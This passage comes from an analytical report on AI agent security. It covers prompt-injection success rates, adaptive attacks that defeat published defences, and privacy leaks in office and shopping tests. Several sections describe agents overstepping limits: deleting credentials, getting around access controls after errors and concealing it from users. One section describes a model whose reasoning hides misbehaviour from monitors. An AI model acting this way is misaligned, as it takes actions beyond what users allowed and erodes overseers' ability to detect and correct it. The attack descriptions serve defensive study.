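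The benchmark uses attacks that expert red-teamers wrote in a public competition. Gray Swan kept the ones that worked against several models, which fits the description of "very strong" attacks in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The card has one chart for indirect injections and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Adding the direct attacks raised the attack success rate for every model. The launch chart's title refers only to "prompt-injection style attacks" and doesn't specify whether direct attacks are included, so the rate for a planted email alone may be lower than 4.7%.

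### Why the formula overshoots

The formula predicts too many successes for all five models, and far too many at a hundred attempts. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. The attacker hijacks the easy tasks within the first few attempts and uses the rest on hard ones. When tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to each task and averaging the results always gives a lower figure than applying it to the average rate.

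The Opus 4.5 results are almost exactly what we would expect if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the test's targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. Other assumptions would fit too, and three numbers are not enough to tell whether the remaining targets are safe or just take longer to break.

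The same clustering appears in Anthropic's later tests of Opus 5. Shade attacked that model 200 times in each of 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of attempts. If every attempt had had the same chance, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

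A low average failure rate may describe an application that is nearly safe or one that an attacker can break in a dozen tries. A company can't tell from the average which it has, so it would have to test its own application with its own tools and documents.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, but a person who sees why one email failed can write a better one, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt.

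Attempts can also add up without a persistent attacker. If 50,000 agents read a web page that contains planted instructions, and each has a 0.1% chance of following them, the expected number of hijacked agents is 50. But many of the agents will be running the same model, so they may fail together. The average is still 50, but the page might hijack none of them or several hundred.

Willison concludes from the Opus 4.5 figures that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, agrees that users have to plan to contain the damage, although he considers the model the most robust available at the time. He thinks agents were still relatively safe mainly because few people were trying hard to attack them.

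### A stronger attacker

A failure rate also depends on the attacker. In the computer-use tests for the Opus 4.5 card, Shade never succeeded when Opus 4.5 reasoned at length, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic and Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade. Anthropic reports in its Opus 4.6 card (February 2026) that this version succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 28.0% of single attempts, and at least once in 78.6% of scenarios when given 200 attempts. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rates were still 17.3% and 64.3%.

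The model was the same, so the rise from zero to 78.6% came from the attacker. That is the best reason to be cautious about any later score of zero. But Anthropic says the stronger test exaggerates the danger, because the scenarios are simple and the agent can always find the planted text, and it expects lower rates in real use.

An informal public challenge somewhat supports that expectation. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it leak a secret. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, which the stronger version of Shade had also broken in 78.6% of scenarios. Nobody got the secret in 6,000 attempts. The volume of email got a Google account suspended, which suggests that attackers who try thousands of times are likely to be noticed.

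If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05%. But they all attacked a single target, so the result mostly shows that this target was hard to break. The agent also had an easier job than the office assistant. Irarrázaval instructed it never to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email, so it could refuse every request for the secret. The office assistant has to work out who should receive the contract comparison and send it to them.

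### Failure rate against reach

A hypothetical example shows how the number of records a system can read changes the comparison. System A's model fails against 0.1% of attacks, and the system can read 100,000 customer records. System B's model fails against 1% of attacks, but the system can read only 1,000 records. An attacker makes ten independent attempts on each system, and a single success exposes every record that system can read.

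*System A: (1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>) × 100,000 ≈ 996 records*

*System B: (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>) × 1,000 ≈ 96 records*

A's model fails a tenth as often as B's, but A can read a hundred times as many records, so its expected exposure is about ten times as high. To match B without giving up any access, A would need a failure rate of about 0.01%.

Now suppose both systems have to read one vital record, such as the board paper with the company's highest price. The chance of losing it is about 1% with A and 9.6% with B. B's narrow access doesn't protect a record that B needs to read, so the better model is much safer for this record.

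The number of attempts affects both comparisons.

| Attempts | A: chance of a breach | A: expected records exposed | B: chance of a breach | B: expected records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 996 | 9.6% | 96 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9,521 | 63.4% | 634 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 63,230 | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

The chance of a breach is also the chance of losing the vital record. By that measure, A goes from about ten times safer than B at ten attempts to less than twice as safe at a thousand. Over the same range, A's expected exposure grows to 63 times B's. A good model is most useful when attackers get few attempts and the sensitive data is a handful of files that the task requires. If attackers can keep trying and most of the data is irrelevant to the task, limits on data access are most valuable.

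Averages aren't always enough to choose between A and B. A company that could survive losing 1,000 records but not 100,000 has a further reason to choose B. A company that would suffer as much from a small breach as from a large one might prefer A, because over ten attempts B is nearly ten times as likely to have a breach.

A company could also put A's model in B's system. Over ten attempts, the chance of a breach would be 1% and the expected exposure about ten records. This is the strongest argument against treating the two approaches as alternatives, although it assumes that the assistant can do its work with access to only 1,000 records.

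The remaining option for the vital record is to control where it can be sent. If a rule on who can receive the record stopped nine out of ten hijackings of B from getting it out, the chance of losing it over ten attempts would fall from 9.6% to about 1%, the same as with A. Whether real rules do this well depends on how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

### Defences that attackers know about

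An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence and improves it after each failure. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks in *The attacker moves second* (2025) to test twelve published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the results, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

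Several kinds of model-level protection failed. Attack success rates exceeded 95% against spotlighting, which marks outside text in the prompt, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. They exceeded 90% against the filters PromptGuard and Model Armor, and reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Human red-teamers reached a 100% success rate.

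Narisetty and colleagues also cite research by Jia and colleagues on a detector called Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of the attacks in another set, and all of them when the attacker adapted.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a defence's score on a fixed set of attacks. They are weaker evidence about the best models of 2026, which came later and which developers trained against far more attacks. Some of the attacks that Narisetty and colleagues describe also need the model's weights, which outsiders have for open-weight models but not for Claude or GPT. Developers have still accepted the main point. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its system cards for Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 5, and warns that fixed datasets can give a "false sense of security".

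Narisetty and colleagues apply the same criticism to data-level protection, so the low attack success rates reported for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent might also be misleading. These systems should resist attacks better, because an attacker has to achieve the goal through actions the rules allow, and clever wording does not change how a rule works. But this remains an expectation until people try hard to break them.

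### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test on Progent, attacking the language model that writes its rules. They presented the malicious action as harmless and already approved, hoping the model would add it to the rules.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which also wrote the rules. The team used eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo and ran the whole experiment three times.

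| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded: workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed: average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the average success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did not raise it again. However, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the instruction sound harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. The low rate may therefore be due as much to the weak attack as to Progent.

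The average also includes the workspace tasks, but we can't use these to judge Progent because attacks on them failed even without it. In one of these tasks, the agent was asked to summarise the day's appointments, and it ignored the instructions it found in the calendar.

Narisetty and colleagues list several more limits. They tested one defence against one type of attack, on a weak model, and their results have not been peer-reviewed. They did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions, the obvious way around a list of rules. They build security tools for agents on this kind of foundation, so they had an interest in seeing Progent work. Progent's developers reported similar rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% when they attacked their own system with GPT-4o writing the rules, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to the small model.

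With the protection in place, task completion fell by about two-fifths, and each task needed around 15 times as many model calls. Progent reported little loss in task completion with GPT-4o, so some of the drop here may come from having a weaker model write the rules.

### FlowSeal and the release check

The most useful direct comparison of the two approaches, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), involves no prompt injection. It studies personal agents that hold someone's private information and receive messages from people who want it. In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife tries to get it.

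The comparison included five model-level defences. Three were increasingly elaborate system prompts that an earlier project, SPR, had produced by repeatedly attacking an agent and strengthening its instructions. The other two were a privacy prompt called PrivacyLens-Defense and FAN-LCF, a model that filters outgoing messages. The second SPR prompt required the agent to check the identity of anyone asking for information, then ask the person concerned for consent and wait for the answer.

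Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that don't look like requests for information. One presents the disclosure as a contribution to a shared document. Another asks the agent to correct a list, so that the agent's edits show which entries are true. The third puts the request in one channel and the disclosure in another. The agent may never start the consent procedure for any of these attacks, because it doesn't identify the request as one the procedure covers.

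Their own defence, FlowSeal, attaches an owner to each private record. Code intercepts every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent has noticed a privacy issue. If the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records the agent has read and labels it "safe" or "blocked". That model doesn't receive the conversation, so the requester cannot argue with it directly.

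The table shows the share of private items that leaked under each attack with FlowSeal and with the SPR prompts, along with two measures of useful work. PrivacyLens-Defense and FAN-LCF each leaked at least 43.8% of private items under each of these attacks.

| Defence | Shared document | Corrected list | Two channels | Harmless tasks completed | Authorised disclosures made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
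| First SPR prompt | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Second SPR prompt | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Third SPR prompt | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

On the shared-document attack, FlowSeal had a leak rate of 0.5%, compared with 31.8% for the first prompt and 52.2% for the second. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, which was far more than the second prompt and 3.5 percentage points below the first prompt's 75.9%, the best rate.

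Hardening a model against known attacks may leave it more vulnerable to new ones. As SPR's prompts became more elaborate, leaks under one of the older attacks fell from 3.4% to 1.9% and then 1.2%. But the second and third prompts leaked considerably more than the first under all three new attacks. Someone who tested only the older attacks would have concluded that the prompts were improving.

FlowSeal's figures depend partly on a model too. Code guarantees that the release check happens, but a model decides the outcome. Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal without that model. When the software blocked everything that would have gone to the model, 1.3% of items leaked under the shared-document attack, and the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When the software let all of it through, 24.9% leaked. Almost all of FlowSeal's usefulness thus comes from a model's judgement. Its formal guarantee,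 that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient, also holds only if the check does not wrongly answer "safe".

The harmless tasks also never required the agent to share anything private. In a separate test, where the person concerned was ready to consent to a legitimate request, FlowSeal made only 32.7% of the disclosures it should have made, compared with 61.0% to 66.6% for the SPR prompts and 85.6% for FAN-LCF. Shim and colleagues attribute the difference to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often. An employee who wanted the office assistant to send salary details to a lender would find these missed disclosures frustrating.

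Shim and colleagues designed the three attacks to defeat prompts, and nobody adapted them to FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues also mention an untested variation that would spread one fact over several messages, each harmless by itself. In a small trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the corrected-list attack leaked 34.7% of items under PrivacyChecker, another model-based defence, and none under FlowSeal.

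The FlowSeal project also leaves prompt injection out of scope, because an injection might make the agent release the information without triggering FlowSeal. It relies on better models and filters to handle injections, and cites OpenAI's progress with GPT-5.6 Sol as a reason for confidence. The project therefore still needs a robust model, even though it criticises enforcement by models.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

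In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that prompt injection would ever be completely fixed, and OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Narisetty and colleagues). OpenAI sells agents exposed to these attacks, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

Failure rates have fallen sharply since then. With auto mode on, Opus 5 withstood every attack in Anthropic's browser test, and GPT-6 Astra failed against only 0.21% of OpenAI's indirect attacks. The Decoder contrasts the browser result with OpenAI's December statement, as if the result might have made the statement outdated.

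The results don't contradict either statement, because David C and OpenAI accepted that attacks could become harder and doubted only that they would stop working altogether. The new models still receive the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, so David C's reason still applies.

The attacks behind the new figures were also less adaptive than they could have been. The browser attacks came from red-teamers who had worked against an older model. For the coding tests, Anthropic trained the attacker on earlier models and ran it against Opus 5. The company normally also runs a live competition in which people attack the newest model directly, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card. Opus 4.5 also scored zero until Gray Swan improved the attacker.

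The results do weaken a conclusion that people draw from these statements, which is that every company should plan as if attacks will get through. A risk that never disappears can still be small enough to accept. If a company will tolerate a probability *q* of at least one success in *k* attempts, the formula for repeated attempts gives the highest failure rate it can accept:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>1/*k*</sup> ≈ *q*/*k*, when *q* is small

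Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance that someone will trick the assistant into sending a misleading summary, and expects five attempts. It needs a failure rate of about 1% per attempt, which the best models achieve in many tests. If losing a record would ruin the company, it might accept only a 1% chance of losing that record over 1,000 attempts. It would then need a failure rate of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

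No published test comes close to demonstrating such a rate. By the usual rule of thumb, the company would need to see about 300,000 attack attempts without one succeeding, and those attempts would have to resemble the attacks it will face. Anthropic's browser test made 1,290 attempts on each model, and Irarrázaval's challenge drew 6,000. The company therefore can't know whether the model is already good enough.

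Repeated attempts matter much less against an access check. If the assistant has no access to the folder that holds the record, the thousandth injected request for it fails just as the first did. The first request may succeed, however, if someone has left the folder open. The company's risk therefore depends mainly on whether its permissions are correct, which it can inspect before an attack.

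## Whether a well-behaved model with wide access still causes harm

The central argument for limiting access needs no attacker. It has four steps:

1. Whether it is proper to disclose something depends on who asks, why, and whose information it is.
2. Those facts are often missing from the model's context.
3. Good intentions do not supply missing facts.
4. So a well-meaning model with wide access will sometimes disclose the wrong thing.

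The first step is well supported. The second is probably true of most offices, but the best-known experiments barely test it because they give the model the facts it needs. Even with those facts, models often disclose information they shouldn't.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published an account of privacy called contextual integrity. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting, and that no information is private or public in itself. For example, a patient expects a doctor to describe an illness to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

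An information flow has five elements: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes (for example, in confidence or with consent). Changing any one of them can make a proper disclosure improper.

Suppose the contract draft contains a comment giving the latest delivery date the company would accept, and a colleague, Priya, has written to tell the employee she is away for surgery. In every row below, the employee is the sender, acting through the office assistant.

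| Information | About | Recipient | Condition | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest acceptable delivery date | The company | The manager | The manager has to approve the contract | Yes |
| The same date | The company | The supplier | The two sides are still negotiating | No |
| Priya's surgery | Priya | The manager | Priya wrote in confidence | No |
| Priya's surgery | Priya | The manager | Priya asked the employee to pass it on | Yes |

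The last two rows differ only in the condition, which file permissions don't record. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case: an assistant should not tell John's manager that John is talking to other employers if it learned this from his calendar, but it may if it learned this from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended. Shim and colleagues likewise say that a fixed access rule alone cannot settle whether a disclosure is appropriate.

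Some norms hardly depend on the setting. For example, nobody should email a password to a stranger, and a fixed rule can enforce that. People also disagree about norms. When people checked the labels in a set of simulated office cases for *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), agreement ranged from 82.5% to 95.0%. Some of the errors counted in such tests are therefore cases on which reasonable people disagree.

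### Knowing a norm and following it

PrivacyLens tested models from 2023 and 2024, so its results are dated, but it introduced a testing method that later work still uses. Shao and colleagues collected 493 examples of improper disclosure from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions by paid participants. They turned each into a short story and then into a record of an agent that had already searched the user's mail, calendar or notes and had only the final message left to write.

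In one study, each model answered questions about whether disclosing certain information was acceptable and, separately, wrote messages that could disclose it. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly but leaked the information in 26.4% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly but leaked it in 38.3%. Instructing GPT-4 to protect privacy reduced its leak rate only to 24.5%.

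The gap is real, but the question scores probably overstate how well the models understand the norms. The correct answer was always "no", so a model inclined to say no would have scored well without that understanding. Shao and colleagues also deliberately chose risky cases and vague instructions, so the leak rates do not estimate how often an assistant leaks in ordinary use.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab. Each of its 246 tasks came with a chat, email or note containing both information the agent needed and private facts it did not. In one task, the user asked the agent to comment on a proposed code change that colleagues had discussed in a chat. The agent approved the change as asked, but also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence, which had come up in the same chat.

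The table shows how often each model gave the careful answer when asked about a disclosure, and how often it withheld the private facts when it did the task.

| Model | Careful answer | Withheld when acting | Withheld with a privacy prompt | Tasks completed without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 63.8% | 91.5% | 45.5%, 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 54.1% | 82.1% | 34.1%, 32.1% |
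| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 74.8% | 89.4% | 48.0%, 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 74.8% | 88.2% | 92.3% | 33.3%, 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 40.2%, 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not tested | 90.2% | 93.5% | 35.0%, 30.9% |

Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that asking a model about privacy makes it look more careful than it is. However, they appear to have used task-completion rates instead of privacy scores in that comparison. The table uses the privacy scores from their main results. With those scores, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4 Turbo did about as well when acting as when answering questions, and both Llama models did better when acting. Part of the reason may be that the Llama agents failed most of their tasks, and an agent that stops before writing a post cannot leak anything in it.

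The privacy prompt was much more effective here than in PrivacyLens. It included worked examples. Most of its benefit came on forum posts, the longest texts the agents wrote. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 forum-post tasks without the prompt and in 18 with it. For comments on GitLab, the number rose from 10 of 20 tasks to 11.

CI-Work is the closest match to the office assistant. Fu and colleagues wrote 125 workplace requests in which an agent searches simulated mail, chats and calendars, then sends someone a message. The search normally turns up four items that belong in the message and four that the recipient should not see. In one case, a data scientist asks her department head for a larger computing budget. The agent finds the usage figures she needs, and also evidence that she plays video games while the machines are down.

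| Model | Messages with at least one improper item | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |

GPT-5 disclosed 11.2% of the improper items. Each message could leak up to four. If the leaks were independent, 38% of messages would contain at least one. Only 27.8% did, so the leaks were concentrated in fewer messages. Messages that leaked anything leaked about 1.6 of the four items on average.

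The models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, and less to junior staff than to superiors. They were worse at judging whether a particular fact was appropriate for a particular recipient, and sometimes revealed a company's walk-away price during a negotiation. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models included more of what the message needed but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes avoid leaking a secret because they overlook it.

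GPT-5 leaked more when the user gave ordinary instructions, such as asking it to be thorough. When the user listed sources to consult, the share of messages with an improper item nearly doubled. The messages also included fewer of the necessary items.

The argument for limiting access is more useful as a claim about models that are trying to help and are fairly good at it. If "aligned" includes sound judgement about every fact and every recipient, supporters of the model-first approach can fairly object that a model that breaks norms it can state is not well aligned, so these tests show only that alignment is unfinished. But no company can check that its model meets that standard, and the tested models did not meet it.

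### Why wider access adds errors

These tests show that models misjudge disclosures, but they don't show that wide access is the cause. The best evidence that it is comes from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), which studied assistants that remember facts about a user from earlier conversations.

The study used ten fictional people, each with about 147 stored facts on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. For each task, the model received all of a person's facts and wrote a message to a landlord, a doctor, a bank or someone else. The average task called for about 7 of the facts and required the model to withhold about 84. The rest were too ambiguous to count either way.

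A fact counts as leaked if the model ever reveals it in a task where it should not, so leaks add up with ordinary use, much as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it did every task five times, the share rose to 25.1% because it leaked different facts each time.

In a further test, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of needed facts constant and gave the model access to more and more facts that it should withhold. The extra access steadily increased violations, while the share of needed facts in the messages stayed the same.

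Excluding whole subjects from the model's memory would not have been enough, because many of the errors involved facts from a relevant subject. When writing to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it did not need. Other errors were harder to excuse, such as when a model writing to a landlord about a lease gave the date a licensing board had suspended the user's nursing licence.

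The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 classified facts as proper to share or not by role-playing people with different attitudes to privacy, which may have biased the results in its favour. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the published dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Neither problem obviously explains why adding unneeded facts increased the leaks.

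The office tests support the same conclusion. As Fu and colleagues raised the number of needed and improper items from one of each to twelve of each, more of GPT-5's messages contained a leak. Some of that increase is expected, because a message with twelve chances to leak will leak more often than a message with one. But the messages also included a smaller share of the needed items, which suggests that the extra material made the task harder.

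### Disclosure through clicks

An agent that uses websites can reveal a fact without writing it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants glucose test strips and whose messages also mention a divorce. The agent might reveal the divorce to the shop by typing "for recently divorced women" into the search box, or by typing only "glucose test strips" and then clicking a filter labelled "Recently Divorced".

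Roh and colleagues ran 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using two agent programs and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in all. They counted the times an agent revealed a fact that the purchase did not require. These are the counts of direct disclosures for GPT-4o:

| Site | Agent program | In typed text | In clicks and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Browser-Use | 182 | 905 |
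| Amazon | AutoGen | 4 | 223 |
| eBay | AutoGen | 46 | 342 |
| eBay | Browser-Use | 58 | 28 |

Clicks revealed more than text in every row but the last, though Roh and colleagues describe the pattern as general and emphasise the first row, where clicks revealed five times as much as text. The counts include any personal detail the task did not need, even a preference for Bluetooth headphones, so a large count need not mean serious harm. Still, a filter that reads only what the agent types would have missed most of the disclosures in three of the four settings.

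In a small trial with 13 invented users, instructing the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Roh and colleagues suspect that mentioning irrelevant facts drew the model's attention to them. Removing those facts beforehand worked better, and task completion rose by up to 17.9 percentage points. That gain is less certain because Browser-Use relied on the agent's own model to report whether it had succeeded.

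In the SPILLage test, a model removed the irrelevant facts and people checked the result. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o filter the user's data before each AgentDAM task, the results were unsatisfactory. Giving an agent only the data it needs clearly helps, but a model that shares too much may be a poor choice for deciding which data the agent needs.

### When the facts really are missing

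In most of these tests, the context identified the recipient and the purpose. An assistant in a real office often has less information. It may have no record that Priya told the manager about her surgery over lunch, or that the negotiation ended this morning, and training can't supply facts that nobody wrote down.

The third step of the argument still leaves out two options. A well-meaning model that lacks a fact can ask for it or omit the doubtful detail, though the employee then has to answer the questions, and a message without the detail may be useless. In CIMemories, GPT-4o had the fewest violations, at 14.8%, but included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. Wide access makes caution more of a burden, because an assistant that reads more private facts has to ask about more of them.

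The clearest test of missing information concerns the actions of coding agents rather than disclosures. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to clean up a folder of five files: two rubbish files, two project files and a backup of login credentials. The user wanted only the rubbish deleted, but three of the four agents also deleted the credentials.

The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do. When the researchers removed that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of cases. One sentence of context prevented the error, which supports giving the model more information. But users rarely write that sentence, and the survey suggests the agent was matching the wording of the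 stated limit rather than working out the limits from the task.

More context would not have prevented every error, either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions and finds that failing to follow instructions was the largest cause of trouble, at 36.5%, while losing track of earlier constraints and decisions accounted for 4.3%. Agents also sometimes treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

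### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can exceed its instructions by doing too much or by reading too much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) calls these action overreach and data overreach. An agent that reads someone's bank activity to help budget for a trip commits data overreach, even if reading it improves the budget.

An agent can access more data than its task needs even when each step is reasonable. In an invented example from *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a user asks for help preparing for a meeting with a customer. The agent looks up the customer, then searches their emails. One email mentions a competitor's prices, so the agent searches for information on the competitor. That search leads it to a market analysis, and from there to the company's confidential strategy documents.

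If the employee is allowed to open those documents, every permission check passes. Du and colleagues argue that access control gives people broad rights on the assumption that most act in good faith, fear the consequences of misuse, and can do only a limited amount in a day. An agent works far faster and faces no consequences, so rights that are safe for an employee may be too broad for the employee's assistant.

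Telling the agent to use less data does not solve this, as *GapLeak* (2026) shows with agents that browse the web. When an agent lacked something it needed, it tended to turn to more sensitive sources that it could reach but was not authorised to use. Instructing agents to follow least privilege only partly reduced disclosure, and they completed fewer tasks. The tests also used websites with manipulated guidance, so the results overstate what would happen without an attacker.

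An agent can overstep its authority after an ordinary error, even if no one has manipulated it. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes tests in which researchers exposed agents running on GPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude models to harmless errors, such as missing files and inaccessible web pages. In 64.9% of the runs where an agent encountered an error, it did something unsafe, such as exploring systems without authorisation or getting around access controls. Not all of these attempts were serious or successful, but in half of the cases the agent did not tell the user what it had done.

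*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded what someone had asked of it, and sorts the pressures behind them into 14 types. Only two types involve malice, and an agent could meet the other twelve in ordinary work. The collection includes only reported cases, so it cannot show how common they are.

Developers can train models to stay within their authority. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra does so more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That comparison does not show how often either model misbehaved. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If the flags relied partly on that reasoning, Astra may have received fewer of them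 partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

The improvement may not carry over to later versions. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the newer model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision suggests that OpenAI treats this as a serious fault and can find it before release.

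More capable models do not automatically stay in scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out authorised break-ins to find security flaws, work in which attacking a system outside the agreement may be a crime. Models with very similar ability differed considerably in how well they kept to the agreed targets. The agents could reach the goal only by breaking the rules, so the violation rates are an upper limit on what to expect when a permitted route exists.

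### What better judgement can correct

The strongest reply to the central argument is that these are errors of judgement, so better judgement will reduce them, whereas access limits allow proper and improper uses of a permitted file alike.

Training can improve this kind of judgement a great deal. *It Takes Two* (2026) tests a training method called SELFCI on CIMemories, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a very small model. Over 48 tasks with five tries each, the untrained model wrongly revealed about 26% of the facts. Another training method reduced this to about 21%, and SELFCI reduced it to below 5%. If a very small model can improve that much, the failures of larger ones are probably not permanent.

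The newest models may already leak much less than those in the published tests. The latest OpenAI model in CI-Work is GPT-5, a generation behind GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra leaked something in 4.3% of the relevant cases, which is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 27.8% in CI-Work because the tests differ. Even 4.3% is high for regular use. An assistant that handled ten such cases a week would have about a 36% chance of leaking something each week, if the cases were independent.

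Later training can also undo the improvement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it share sensitive facts where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a model to its own work could therefore unintentionally weaken the model's judgement about privacy.

Prompts help less than training and usually make the model less useful. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider who was sending what to whom, the share of messages containing improper items fell from 27.8% to 22.1%, but the share of needed items it included also fell, from 93.0% to 84.9%.

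Giving the model more context can conflict with limiting its access. To learn whether Priya agreed to share her news, the assistant may have to read more of her mail, which gives it more to leak. The conflict is smaller when the useful context is about the request itself, because the employee can state who the recipient is, what the message is for and what to leave out without giving the assistant more private data.

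The three kinds of protection correct different errors.

| Error | A better model | Limits on what it reads | Control over where data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a file the task never needed | Makes it less likely | Prevent it, if someone knew the task did not need the file | Stops it if the recipient may not read the file |
| Includes an improper detail from a file the task needs | Makes it less likely | Do not help unless someone removes the detail first | Can stop it only by blocking the message |
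| Does not know that a fact was told in confidence | Can ask, or leave the fact out | Help only if the fact is out of reach | Can require the employee's approval |
| Reveals a fact through clicks | Makes it less likely | Prevent it if the fact is absent | Misses it if the check covers only text |
| Searches for another way in after an error | Makes it less likely | Stop it where the agent has no access | Stops only what leaves the application |

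People who put the model first have their best case in the second row. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to write to the supplier and press for an earlier delivery date. The assistant needs the product names and quantities from the contract draft, which also contains the comment with the latest acceptable date. The employee may open the draft, so an access check lets all of it through. If the draft's label excludes the supplier, a flow check blocks the whole email, including the quantities the supplier already knows. A model with good judgement can write the email and leave the date out.

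The company could also have kept the date in a separate file that the assistant could not open. Then even a model with poor judgement could have written the email without revealing the date, but whoever wrote the comment would have had to think to put the date in that file instead.

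## Whether organisations can keep sensitive data out of reach

In the payroll spreadsheet example, the access check worked but the folder's permissions were wrong. People who favour limiting what a model can read have to assume that such mistakes are rare or that a company can find and correct them. The mistakes may not be rare. In its documents, Microsoft calls oversharing, in which a file's permissions are wider than its owner intended, one of the most common risks companies face when they deploy Copilot.

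### How permissions drift

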